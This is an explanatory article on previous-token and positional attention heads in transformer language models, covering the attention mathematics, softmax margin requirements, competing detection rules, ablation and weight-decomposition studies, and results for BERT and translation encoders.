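# Previous-token and positional attention heads in transformer language models

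## What is a previous-token head?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Most of its computation handles each token separately. Only the attention heads, several of which run in parallel in every layer, move information between tokens. A previous-token head is an attention head that takes most of its information from the token immediately before the current one, whatever the two tokens are. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that "probably every language model" implements this behaviour.

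Tokenisers usually split unusual surnames. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), "Dursley" is split into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the sentence "Mr Dursley slept" has five tokens. An ideal previous-token head would have the following attention pattern on them, which is a table of weights for how much each token reads from each token available to it.

| Reading token | Mr | D | urs | ley | slept |
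|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| D | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| urs | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| ley | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| slept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row shows the attention weights from one token, which sum to one. The dashes mark later tokens, which a model that generates text from left to right cannot attend to. "Mr" has no previous token, so all its weight falls on itself. From the second row on, the ones form a line just below the main diagonal. Replacing "slept" with "left" would not change any of the weights. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* identifies its previous-token head from plots of the first layer's attention patterns, where one head reliably shows this line.

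Trained heads vary widely in how closely they match the ideal. In the small four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues analyzed, the clearest previous-token head puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports heads in three openly released models (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE) that attend almost exclusively to the previous token.

The offset is the distance from a token back to the token it attends to. An offset of 0 means the token itself, 1 means the previous token, and 2 means the one before that. A positional head is one whose attention depends mainly on offset and hardly on which tokens are present. A previous-token head is a positional head with most of its attention at offset 1, though studies differ on how much counts as "most". Early descriptions were looser. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda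 and colleagues, 2021) describes "primarily positional" heads, including one that attends either to the current token or to the previous one. Another favours the previous token but leaves some weight on the current token and the one two back.

### From vectors to an attention pattern

At every position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of learned numbers representing the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. The vector had 512 entries in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in a large model. A single head works with far fewer dimensions, often 64 or 128, so it reads from and writes to small subspaces of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer writes to a subspace stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream at "ley" can therefore carry the identity of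 "ley" in some directions and information copied from "urs" in others.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out how a head gets from these vectors to its weights. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i, leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales it first. Three learned matrices produce a query for the reading token, and a key and a value for each token it might read:

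qᵢ = xᵢW_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼW_K,  vⱼ = xⱼW_V

The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length d_k, gives the logit, a raw score for the pair:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_k

The softmax turns the logits in row i into positive weights that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Finally, the head takes the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The division by √d_k comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. Without it, vectors with many dimensions tend to produce very large dot products, which cause numerical problems and weak gradients in training.

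Suppose "ley" has logits of 0, 0, 5 and 0 for "Mr", "D", "urs" and itself. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, the softmax gives "urs" a weight of 148/151, or 98%.

"Slept" does not appear in that sum because the causal mask sets the logit of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. The mask is there because the model is trained to predict the next token, and the task would be trivial if that token were already in view. Models with this mask, such as the GPT family, are called decoders. Encoders, such as BERT, have no causal mask, so their positional heads can learn to attend to the next token as easily as the previous one. *exBERT* (2019), which presents a tool for browsing attention patterns, shows a head that pointed to the next word in all 50 cases returned by a search.

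The four matrices act only in pairs. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas gives a logit of xᵢ(W_Q W_Kᵀ)xⱼᵀ / √d_k and an output of Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(W_V W_O). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two matrix products as W_QK and W_OV. W_QK, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and W_OV, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there.

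Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two separately with a thought experiment in which a model with only attention layers runs twice, first to record all its attention patterns and then with those patterns frozen. The second run is a linear function of the input tokens (again ignoring normalisation), so all the nonlinearity was in the patterns.

With the ideal pattern, the sum over j has a single nonzero term, and the head's output at position i is xᵢ₋₁W_OV. A head that puts 60% of its attention on the previous token outputs 0.6 times that term, plus a weighted sum of the corresponding terms for the other positions it attends to. The attention pattern doesn't determine what information the head copies. Two heads could have identical patterns but different OV circuits, so that one copies the previous token's identity and the other copies, for example, only whether it was plural.

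Two previous-token heads in different layers can together move information two places. After the first head acts, the stream at "urs" holds something about "D", and the head in the later layer can pass that on to "ley". This corresponds to multiplying the ideal pattern by itself, which moves the line one place further down. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this might be why they often saw heads at offset 1 but none at offset 2.

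### Why the token before matters

At each position, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. At "ley", the input to the first layer identifies only that token, not its neighbours. A model with no layers would have to predict the next token from that alone. Elhage and colleagues observe that it could at best reproduce bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Larger models still contain something like this. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) finds small subsets of a transformer's parameters that map the current token to a next token, and reports that they are necessary and sufficient for basic predictions.

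A bigram model predicts each token from only the one before it, which is often too little context when words are split into several tokens. The token "ley" could be the end of Dursley, Huxley or Presley, and different words tend to follow each name. Even finishing the name takes more than one token of context, because "urs" appears inside many words and only some of them continue with "ley". A trigram model, the next step up, uses the previous two tokens. For a transformer to do the same, it must combine the current token with the one before it. The current token is already in the residual stream at its position, but only attention can move information there from the previous token's position.

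The information a previous-token head copies must be marked as coming from the previous token. Suppose "Mr Dursley" is split into "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley". If a head combined the first three tokens without recording their order, the model could not identify which one came right before "ley". Later layers can reuse the copied information for other purposes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes one case, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

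### Where positions come from

Apart from the mask, nothing in the formulas above depends on position. If the first layer received only token embeddings, two occurrences of "the" would get the same logit however far apart they were. Shuffling the tokens before "slept" would not change the output of a first-layer head at "slept". So most transformers add a position encoding, and the designs fall into a few families.

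The original transformer used sinusoidal encodings, which are fixed vectors made of sines and cosines of the position number at different frequencies. The model adds these vectors to the token embeddings. Learned absolute embeddings are added in the same way, but training sets the vector for each position, up to some maximum length. Relative biases are instead added to the attention logits and depend on the distance between tokens. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) explains that these biases are learned in T5, while ALiBi uses a fixed linear penalty. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which is now the default according to *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026), rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so that position affects their dot product only through the offset between them. Some models have no position encoding (NoPE), and *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026)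 cites several studies in which such decoders still infer the order of their tokens.

### The margin a head needs

Whatever the encoding, the logits have to come out right. Adding the same constant to every logit in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the quantity of interest is the margin, the amount by which the previous token's logit exceeds the others. Suppose the reading token has n tokens available, itself included. Let the previous token lead by a margin Δ and let all the other logits be equal. The weight on the previous token is then

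p = exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + n − 1)

and solving for the margin gives

Δ = ln( p(n − 1) / (1 − p) ) = ln(n − 1) + ln( p / (1 − p) )

To put 90% of its attention on one token out of 1,000, a head needs a margin of ln(8,991), or about 9.1. With d_k = 64, that is a gap of about 73 between the dot products before scaling. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, in which several tokens share the top score. In the right-hand form, the first term depends only on the number of competing tokens, and the second only on how sharp the attention should be. At p = 0.5 the second term is zero, which gives the rule of thumb in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that putting half the attention on one token requires a margin of about ln(n).

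| Tokens available (n) | Margin for 50% | Margin for 90% | Margin for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 |

Each tenfold increase in context adds about 2.3 to the margin needed to keep the same share of attention on the previous token. If the margin stays at 9.1, that share falls from 90% at 1,000 tokens to 47% at 10,000 and 8% at 100,000. The margin of 5 that gave "urs" 98% of the attention among four tokens would give it 13% among a thousand. The share also falls within a single text, because each token in a decoder can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so later tokens have more to attend to. A head with a constant margin would therefore draw a line in its attention pattern that is crisp at the top and fainter towards the bottom.

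The margin also cannot keep growing forever. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when logits stay within fixed bounds, every softmax weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n. It also shows that a finite vocabulary imposes such bounds on heads that attend over the whole context. Even at short lengths, softmax can only approximate the ideal pattern, because exp(s) is positive for any finite logit s, so the zeros below the diagonal can never be exact. Vasylenko and colleagues get exact zeros by replacing softmax with α-entmax, which gives low scores zero weight. At α = 1.5, a margin of 2 is enough to put all the weight on one token at any context length.

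The required margin depends on the assumption that the competing logits are equal. If they vary around an average, the head needs a larger margin over that average, because the exponential gives disproportionate weight to the high ones. For normally distributed logits with a standard deviation of 2, the margin must be about 2 larger. If the logits instead fall steadily with distance, remote tokens add almost nothing to the sum, and the required margin levels off as the context grows.

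A previous-token head also has to maintain the margin between the previous token's attention score and the others, whatever the current and previous tokens are. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and any token 300 places back that matches the query well reduces the margin.

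## How is such a head recognised, and is a single head the right unit?

One way to find previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, is to run many texts through the model and average the attention weights along each diagonal of each head's pattern. In 69 of the 144 heads, the average is highest at offset 1, the diagonal for the previous token. Only L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting both from zero) attends almost exclusively to the previous token, giving it about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. L3H3, which also ranks high, gives it only about twice as much.

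Other studies of GPT-2 small report different totals. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identify two previous-token heads, because they looked only for heads that one task depends on. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, rank the heads by a previous-token score and label those in the top ten that don't already have another label, so the cut-off largely determines the number. Depending on the rule, the model has 69 previous-token heads, about ten, two or one.

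### Rules based on attention weights

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the encoders of translation models. They call a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same offset at least 90% of the time. With aᵢⱼ for the weight from token i to token j, and δ for the offset, the condition is

(share of positions i where the largest aᵢⱼ is at j = i − δ) ≥ 0.9

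This test depends only on which weight is largest, so a head could pass with a weight of 0.08 on the previous token, as long as no other token got more. For every head that passed, though, the largest weight averaged more than 0.8.

The other common measure is the average weight on a diagonal. For a text of N tokens it is

D(δ) = (1 / (N − δ)) · Σᵢ aᵢ,ᵢ₋δ,  with i running from δ + 1 to N

averaged again over many texts. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, call it the average slash score, after the slanting line that a high value makes in the attention pattern. They count a head as "slash-dominant" at an offset if the score there is at least 0.1. They measured it in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from a benchmark of long documents, each cut to 6,000 tokens. The threshold is a compromise, as they acknowledge, since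 a lower one would admit too many heads and a higher one too few. It is also far below the score of nearly 1 that they give for the previous-token head in a textbook induction circuit.

The choice of text also matters, because neighbouring words are usually related and a head that attends by content can often attend to the previous token. Voita and colleagues calculated that always looking at the most common offset from a noun would find the adjective that modifies it 72% of the time in one dataset and 80% in another. In English, adjectives mostly come right before their nouns, so a head that linked the two would look much like a previous-token head whenever it attended from a noun.

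Random tokens remove such relations. Bushnaq and colleagues averaged the weights at offset 1 on random tokens and on text from the training data, and the same head stood out in both. Cheng and colleagues recomputed their scores on 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens. The scores were generally as high as on real documents or higher, and most heads kept at least half of their original score. However, they conclude that most of the heads still qualify using a threshold lowered to 0.05, which a head that started at 0.1 would meet even after losing half its score. The model also never trained on anything like random text, so a head may look purely positional there and still respond to grammar or meaning in ordinary use.

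### Text length and attention sinks

A fixed threshold is easier to pass on short texts than on long ones. On ten-token sentences, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens gives the previous token (offset 1) an average weight of 0.21, because early tokens have so few others to attend to. Such a head would pass a threshold of 0.1 on any text shorter than about 30 tokens. On a 6,000-token text it would score only 0.0014, about 70 times below that threshold.

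A head with a constant margin also scores lower on longer texts. If the margin is 5.1 and the competing logits are equal, its average weight at offset 1 is 0.78 on texts of 100 tokens but only 0.10 on texts of 6,000. This head would pass the 90% rule at every length, since the previous token always has the largest weight.

Attention sinks can also distort a head's score at long offsets. A sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that many heads attend to by default. It appears as a vertical line in the attention pattern, and each offset's diagonal crosses that line once. The crossing is one of thousands of cells on the diagonal at offset 1, but it is the only cell at the longest possible offset, because just one token is that far from the start. In a text of 6,000 tokens, a head that puts 80% of its attention on the first token therefore scores 0.8 at offset 5,999 and would seem to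 specialise in attending 5,999 tokens back.

Cheng and colleagues guard against this by excluding every weight that involves the first four positions. This matters for the long-range heads they also describe, which have offsets above 1,000 and scores of around 0.001, but it changes almost nothing at offset 1. It also cannot correct for the attention that a sink takes from the previous token. A head with 80% of its attention on the first token and 15% on the previous one scores 0.15, although that 15% is three quarters of the remaining 20%. If the head attends to the sink when it has no useful function to perform, its score understates how regularly it attends to the previous token otherwise.

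### A ratio above its own limit

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses a ratio instead, called selectivity. It divides a head's attention to a target by a baseline, and the printed formula is

selectivity = (attention to the target) / (1 / (T − k))

where T is the number of tokens in the context and k the number of target positions. For a previous-token head k is 1. No weight can exceed 1, so the selectivity cannot exceed T − 1, which is 255 for the paper's 256-token test sequences. Yet the paper reports 27,776 for a head in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and 9.8 × 10⁷ for one in Pythia 1B.

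The baseline behind these values must be much smaller than 1/255. It is most likely the attention that the head gives to other positions, which is how the same paper describes the ratio in an experiment on a smaller model that had to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text. Four heads in that experiment gave the codeword 0.146, 0.139, 0.228 and 0.268 of their attention, and their reported selectivities are 42, 43, 76 and 95. Dividing attention by selectivity gives baselines of 0.0035, 0.0032, 0.0030 and 0.0028, whereas a fixed baseline would be the same for all four heads. The paper also mentions switching to 32-bit numbers for early versions of Pythia 1B because baseline attention was too small for 16-bit numbers, which can easily represent 1/255.

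A measured baseline gives the ratio a simple meaning. Let p be the weight on the previous token and n the number of tokens available. If the baseline is the average weight on all the others, then

selectivity = p / ((1 − p) / (n − 1)) = p(n − 1) / (1 − p)

If the competing logits are equal, this is exp(Δ), where Δ is the head's margin. On that assumption, some of the reported values convert as follows for 256 tokens.

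| Selectivity | Margin | Attention on the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the paper's threshold) | 4.6 | 28% |
| 770 | 6.6 | 75% |
| 27,776 | 10.2 | 99.1% |
| 1.1 × 10⁶ | 13.9 | 99.98% |
| 9.8 × 10⁷ | 18.4 | 99.9997% |

Selectivity therefore exaggerates differences among the sharpest heads. The bottom value in the table is about 3,500 times the middle one, but the two heads would copy almost exactly the same thing. The translation also fails if the baseline leaves out the first token, because a head with 30% of its attention on the previous token and nearly all the rest on a sink could then reach 10⁸ as well.

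Sinks also affect the classification. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* compares each head's selectivity for several targets, including the previous, current and first tokens. A previous-token head must have a selectivity of at least 100 for the previous token, and higher than for any other target. A head that attends mostly to a sink does not qualify, even if the rest of its attention is regular.

The labels also depend on the position from which attention is measured. The paper first classified heads in the 124-million-parameter model by their attention from the last token, then repeated the test from five positions between 50 and 255. Seven of the nine previous-token heads kept their label at all five. Most of the inconsistency was between the previous-token and current-token labels.

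### Shuffling the tokens

None of these scores directly separates attention to a position from attention to the token there. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that does, by permuting the tokens. A head behaves positionally if its attention weights stay at the same positions, and symbolically if they move with the tokens.

Suppose the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley", "slept" are reordered as "urs", "ley", "Mr", "D", "slept". From "slept", a previous-token head attends to "ley" in the first order and "D" in the second, because its weight stays on the fourth position. A head that attends to titles follows "Mr" from the first position to the third. The positional score is high when attention stays on the same positions, and the symbolic score is high when it follows the tokens. Evenly spread attention scores high on both, since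 reordering equal weights changes nothing, so a high positional score is informative only if the symbolic score is low. Urrutia and colleagues call a head with that combination "pure". In the 12-layer models they trained, with one head per layer, both scores began high because untrained heads attend almost evenly.

The test does not distinguish previous-token heads from other positional heads. Attention that always goes to the first token also stays in place when the other tokens move. The offset can also vary with the token attending. In one of Urrutia and colleagues' tasks, a number sets how many places the model must look back, so a head attends one place back from "1" and two places back from "2". They classify this head as positional because it finds its target by position, not content, but its attention pattern would show several faint diagonals.

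Five hypothetical heads show how much the rules' results can differ. Each head behaves the same way throughout the text. The selectivities are averages for the thousandth token, using a measured baseline.

| Where the head attends | Passes the 90% rule | Average weight at least 0.1 | Selectivity at least 100, and highest for the previous token | Weights stay in place when tokens move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
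| 60% previous token, the rest spread evenly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 8% previous token, the rest spread evenly | yes | no | no | yes |
| 80% first token, 15% previous token, the rest spread evenly | no | yes | no | yes |
| All on the previous token half the time, on scattered words chosen by content otherwise | no | yes | yes | partly |
| All on one of offsets 1 to 4, equally often, as set by the current token | no | yes | yes | yes |

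The 90% rule and the average weight agree only on the first head. The second is a weak but perfectly consistent previous-token head, while the fourth is strong but inconsistent. Requiring both a high average and a 90% share would exclude the second and fourth heads, but would also miss the third, which attends to a sink as well as to the previous token.

### Attention patterns and causal importance

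Even a perfect diagonal in the attention pattern shows only where a head reads. The OV circuit might write very little, or write something that no later layer uses. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira point to a long debate over whether attention patterns explain a model's behaviour, including work in which researchers manipulated such explanations.

Voita and colleagues measured each head's confidence and importance separately. Confidence is the head's average largest attention weight, excluding the end-of-sentence token. For importance, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the model's top prediction and divides it among earlier parts of the network. The two measures mostly agreed, and positional heads tended to rank high on both. The clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which had low confidence. To test importance more directly,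 they multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates, which shut off the heads that were least needed.

Wang and colleagues worked in the opposite order, first finding which heads mattered and then examining where they attended. They studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Part of the computation relies on induction heads, which at the second "John" attend to the token after the first "John". To find out which earlier heads direct this attention, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of one earlier head at a time with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect the induction heads only through their keys at the token after the first "John".

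For two heads, this had a significant effect on the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". The researchers looked at attention patterns only afterwards, using repeated sequences of random tokens, and found that both heads attended mainly to the previous token. This is better evidence of a head's function than a diagonal in its attention pattern, but it covers only one task. The many other heads whose strongest diagonal is at offset 1 may serve different purposes.

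Ablation can also make a head seem less important than it is. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. The result also depends on what replaces the missing output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set it to zero, possibly because later layers rely on its average value, so they replaced it with its average over similar sentences.

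*Spectral Probe-Circuits* removes heads by setting their outputs to zero and compares the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. In the 124-million-parameter model, the task was to repeat a token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Removing any one of the three previous-token heads tested lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, from 16.1%, while removing a single induction head lowered it by 5 to 10 points. The previous-token heads may still contribute, since in larger models removing eight or nine such heads together reduced accuracy on the same task to zero or close to it.

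Removing a single random set of heads is a weak control, because the effect sometimes varies widely from one set to another. In one test on Pythia 1B, removing a random set raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further random sets gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.3%, with an average of 8.02%, and the paper reports no consistent explanation for the variation.

### One behaviour across several heads

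All the methods so far treat the head as the unit to classify or remove. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split each of a model's weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, without regard to the boundaries between heads. Each subcomponent detects one direction in its input and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output. They trained the decomposition so that each token would need as few subcomponents as possible, and removing any combination of the others would change the model's predictions little. Their model has four layers, six heads per layer, 67 million parameters and rotary position encoding. On average, 205 of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use matter at each token.

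A piece can belong to several heads because the six heads in a layer share one large query matrix. Each head owns 128 of its 768 output dimensions, and a single piece can write to all of them. The same holds for keys. The logit in head h between tokens i and j is then a sum over pairs of query and key pieces, where each pair contributes

(activation of the query piece at i) × (activation of the key piece at j) × g(h, i − j)

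The factor g depends only on the pair, the head and the offset. If both pieces are active on almost every token, and by similar amounts, the contribution depends mainly on the offset, as positional attention requires.

By the usual measures, this model has one clear previous-token head, L1H1, although several others in the same layer also attend substantially to the previous token. To find the source of the behaviour, Bushnaq and colleagues started with the largest query and key pieces in layer 1, q:316 and k:329. These are also the pieces needed most often, q:316 on 96.7% of tokens and k:329 on 99.8%, according to trained estimates of causal importance. Both have their largest weights in L1H1 and considerable weights in other heads. In several heads, their interaction is strongest at small offsets and becomes weak or negative further back. The pair thus favours recent tokens in general,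 mainly the previous one.

Bushnaq and colleagues then ablated query pieces and measured the change in average attention over a set of prompts. Most ablations had little effect, but removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. They also deleted only the q:316 and k:329 pair's contribution to the logits. On individual prompts, this eliminated recent-token attention in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong.

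The second test is more specific, because q:316 has other uses. It also interacts with a key piece that is active on punctuation, brackets, newlines and a few common words such as "the" and "and". This combination directs several heads to the last boundary in the text, such as the end of a clause or the start of a line, at distances that vary by head. The same combination contributes to L1H1's attention, which helps explain why that head puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The relationship between heads and behaviours can therefore be many-to-many.

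If the heads share the mechanism that determines where they attend, they could all be copying the same information. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by comparing the heads' OV circuits. Each circuit can read from a subspace of at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions and write to a subspace of at most 128. They measured how much these subspaces overlap among the five layer 1 heads with at least some previous-token behaviour, giving more weight to directions in which real activations vary, and compared the results with random matrices.

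The subspaces that the heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly less. L1H1's overlap with L1H0 and L1H2 was close to the random level, and its overlap with the other two was much lower. The subspaces the heads write to overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more. The one exception came from comparing the complete OV matrices, where L1H1 and L1H2 were more alike than chance would predict, even though they write to quite different subspaces. Bushnaq and colleagues describe these effects as very weak, and take them as a hint that the heads mostly carry different information about the previous token. One head can pass on at most 128 of the 768 dimensions at that position, while five with no overlap could pass on 640. The overlaps do not show what the information is, so it is unknown whether, say, one head carries spelling and another grammar.

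The evidence that q:316 and k:329 produce the attention in this model is strong, but the evidence about what the attention is for is weaker, because the ablations measured their effect on attention and not on the model's predictions. The high causal-importance estimates do concern predictions, but they cover everything the two pieces do, including q:316's role in finding boundaries. The decomposition is also imperfect. When Bushnaq and colleagues randomly weakened the supposedly unimportant pieces, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. When they used a strong enough adversarial search to remove pieces, the predictions failed completely.

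### What a count of heads measures

Layer 1 of this model could reasonably be said to have one previous-token head or five, depending on the threshold. Only L1H1 puts most of its attention at offset 1, but five heads, including L1H1, show some previous-token behaviour. All five depend on the same pair of query and key pieces to find the previous token, so they share one mechanism rather than having five. However, they appear to read different parts of that token, so counting only one head would understate what the model learns about it.

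This arrangement would also explain why removing a single previous-token head can do little damage. The remaining heads still bring information from the previous token, and that may be enough for later layers. Ablating the shared query piece would be a harsher test, but it would also disrupt attention to boundaries. Removing the interaction between the two pieces isolates the behaviour best, but it requires decomposing the weights first. So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have done this for one small model.

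Nearly all the available figures for larger models are counts of heads. If one model has a count of 20 and another has 10, the higher count could be due to a lower threshold, shorter test texts, weaker attention sinks or one mechanism spread over more heads. Counts are comparable only when they come from the same rule applied to the same kind and length of text.

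## How regularly do they appear in encoder models?

Because encoders have no causal mask, they can have next-token heads (offset −1) as well as previous-token heads. To attend mainly to one neighbour, an encoder head must distinguish left from right, which is impossible without a position encoding. A head that merely favours nearby tokens would give the left and right neighbours equal weight. In a decoder, the same preference would divide most of the attention between the current token and the previous one, because the mask hides later tokens.

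### BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) made the best-known count, using the English base version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They ran it on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens and averaged each head's attention to the previous, current and next tokens. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half of their attention to the previous token. Five heads, one each in layers 1, 3 and 6 and two in layer 2, gave more than half to the next token. Most heads gave little attention to the current token.

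Nine of 144 heads is only 6%, but 50% of attention is a high threshold. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would give each of them less than 1%. To receive 50%, one token would need a score 4.8 higher than the others before the softmax, if the others were all equal. BERT's attention sinks make the threshold even harder to reach. Each segment contains two separator tokens, which receive more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Changing the attention to these tokens barely affects the model's output, so Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to them when the heads' usual function doesn't apply.

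Some heads are also hard to distinguish from positional ones. Clark and colleagues compared each head's accuracy at linking grammatically related words with that of a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. The best head for linking a noun to another noun that it modifies was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 70.2% for always choosing the next word. On that relation alone, it looks like a next-token head. But the same head beat the next-word rule by almost ten percentage points at linking auxiliary verbs to main verbs, so it responds to more than position.

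### Translation encoders

Voita and colleagues found positional heads in the encoders of models that translate from English into Russian, German and French. Each encoder has six layers of eight heads. Every head that met their 90% rule attended most to either the previous or the next token. In all three language pairs, these heads had average maximum weights above 0.8, as described earlier, and tended to rank high in importance.

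The Russian model was trained on film subtitles, which average 8 tokens per sentence, while the other two were trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset that averages about 24. The heads therefore recur across kinds of text as well as target languages. The source language was always English, so the result provides little evidence about languages with other word orders. High attention weights are also easier to reach on short sentences. Putting 80% of attention on one token requires a score margin of 3.3 among 8 tokens and 4.5 among 24, but 6.2 among the 128 tokens of a full BERT segment.

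Voita and colleagues then pruned the English–Russian encoders with the gates described earlier, freezing the decoder so that it could not compensate for the lost heads. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches human reference translations. On subtitles, removing all but 4 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the score by 0.25 BLEU. On WMT, 10 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model.

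Pruning removed heads with no identifiable role first and positional and syntactic heads last. When the subtitle model had 17 heads left, they still covered every role that Voita and colleagues had identified, including a first-layer head's role of attending to the rarest words in a sentence. With fewer heads, the roles began to merge, and some positional heads also tracked grammatical relations. The encoder kept training during pruning, so the remaining heads were not identical to the original ones. The result is good evidence that using a head to attend to neighbouring tokens is worthwhile even when the model has few heads, but weaker evidence about how much the unpruned model depended on any particular head.

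### Setting the pattern by hand

If a head's attention depends only on position, its pattern can be hard-coded before training. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, did this for seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer and trained the models from scratch. Three of the fixed heads attended only to the current, previous and next token, respectively. Two covered the rest of the sentence, one to the left and one to the right. The last two covered the whole sentence, one favouring its start and the other its end.

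The pattern for the wider left context shows how the broader heads work. It skips the previous token and weights each earlier position j, counting from zero, in proportion to (j + 1)³. At position 5, the four available tokens get 1%, 8%, 27% and 64% of the weight, with the most on the token two places back. At position 21, the token two places back gets only 18%.

These patterns replace only the part of the head that decides where to attend. In the English–German model, fixing the attention patterns of seven heads per layer removed 2.8 million of 91.7 million parameters, which matches the size of the query and key matrices for 42 heads. The value and output matrices remained, so the model still learned what to copy from each position.

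The table gives BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers. Scores are comparable within a row, but not between rows with different test sets.

| Translation | Training sentences | 8 learned heads | 7 fixed, 1 learned | 8 fixed | 1 learned head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean to English | 90,000 | 6.67 | 8.43 | – | 6.14 |
| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 | 31.45 | 28.67 |
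| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 28.97 | 25.03 |
| German to English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 | – | 30.22 |
| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 24.64 | 23.87 |
| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.56 | 30.17 |
| English to German | 11.5 million | 26.75 | 26.52 | – | 26.26 |
| German to English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | – | 32.91 |

On the small datasets, models with seven fixed heads beat fully learned ones by 1.2 to 3.0 BLEU, probably because there was too little data to learn good attention patterns. With 2.9 million sentences, the fixed-head models scored about 0.4 lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 11.5 million, they scored 0.2 lower in one translation direction and 0.6 lower in the other. Fixing the eighth head as well, so that it always attended to the last token, made little difference in the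 four cases tested.

Raganato and colleagues tested which patterns mattered by switching off one at a time in all encoder layers of the trained models. With six decoder layers, switching off the previous-token heads lowered BLEU by 2.7 to 3.3 points, depending on the language pair, and switching off the next-token heads lowered it by 1.4 to 2.2. The wider left context was about as important as the previous token in three of the four cases. Switching off the current-token heads, or those focused on the start or end of the sentence, changed the score by at most 0.3. The previous token mattered more than the next one in every comparison, including those with a single decoder layer, where switching off the previous-token heads lowered BLEU by up to 5.7 points.

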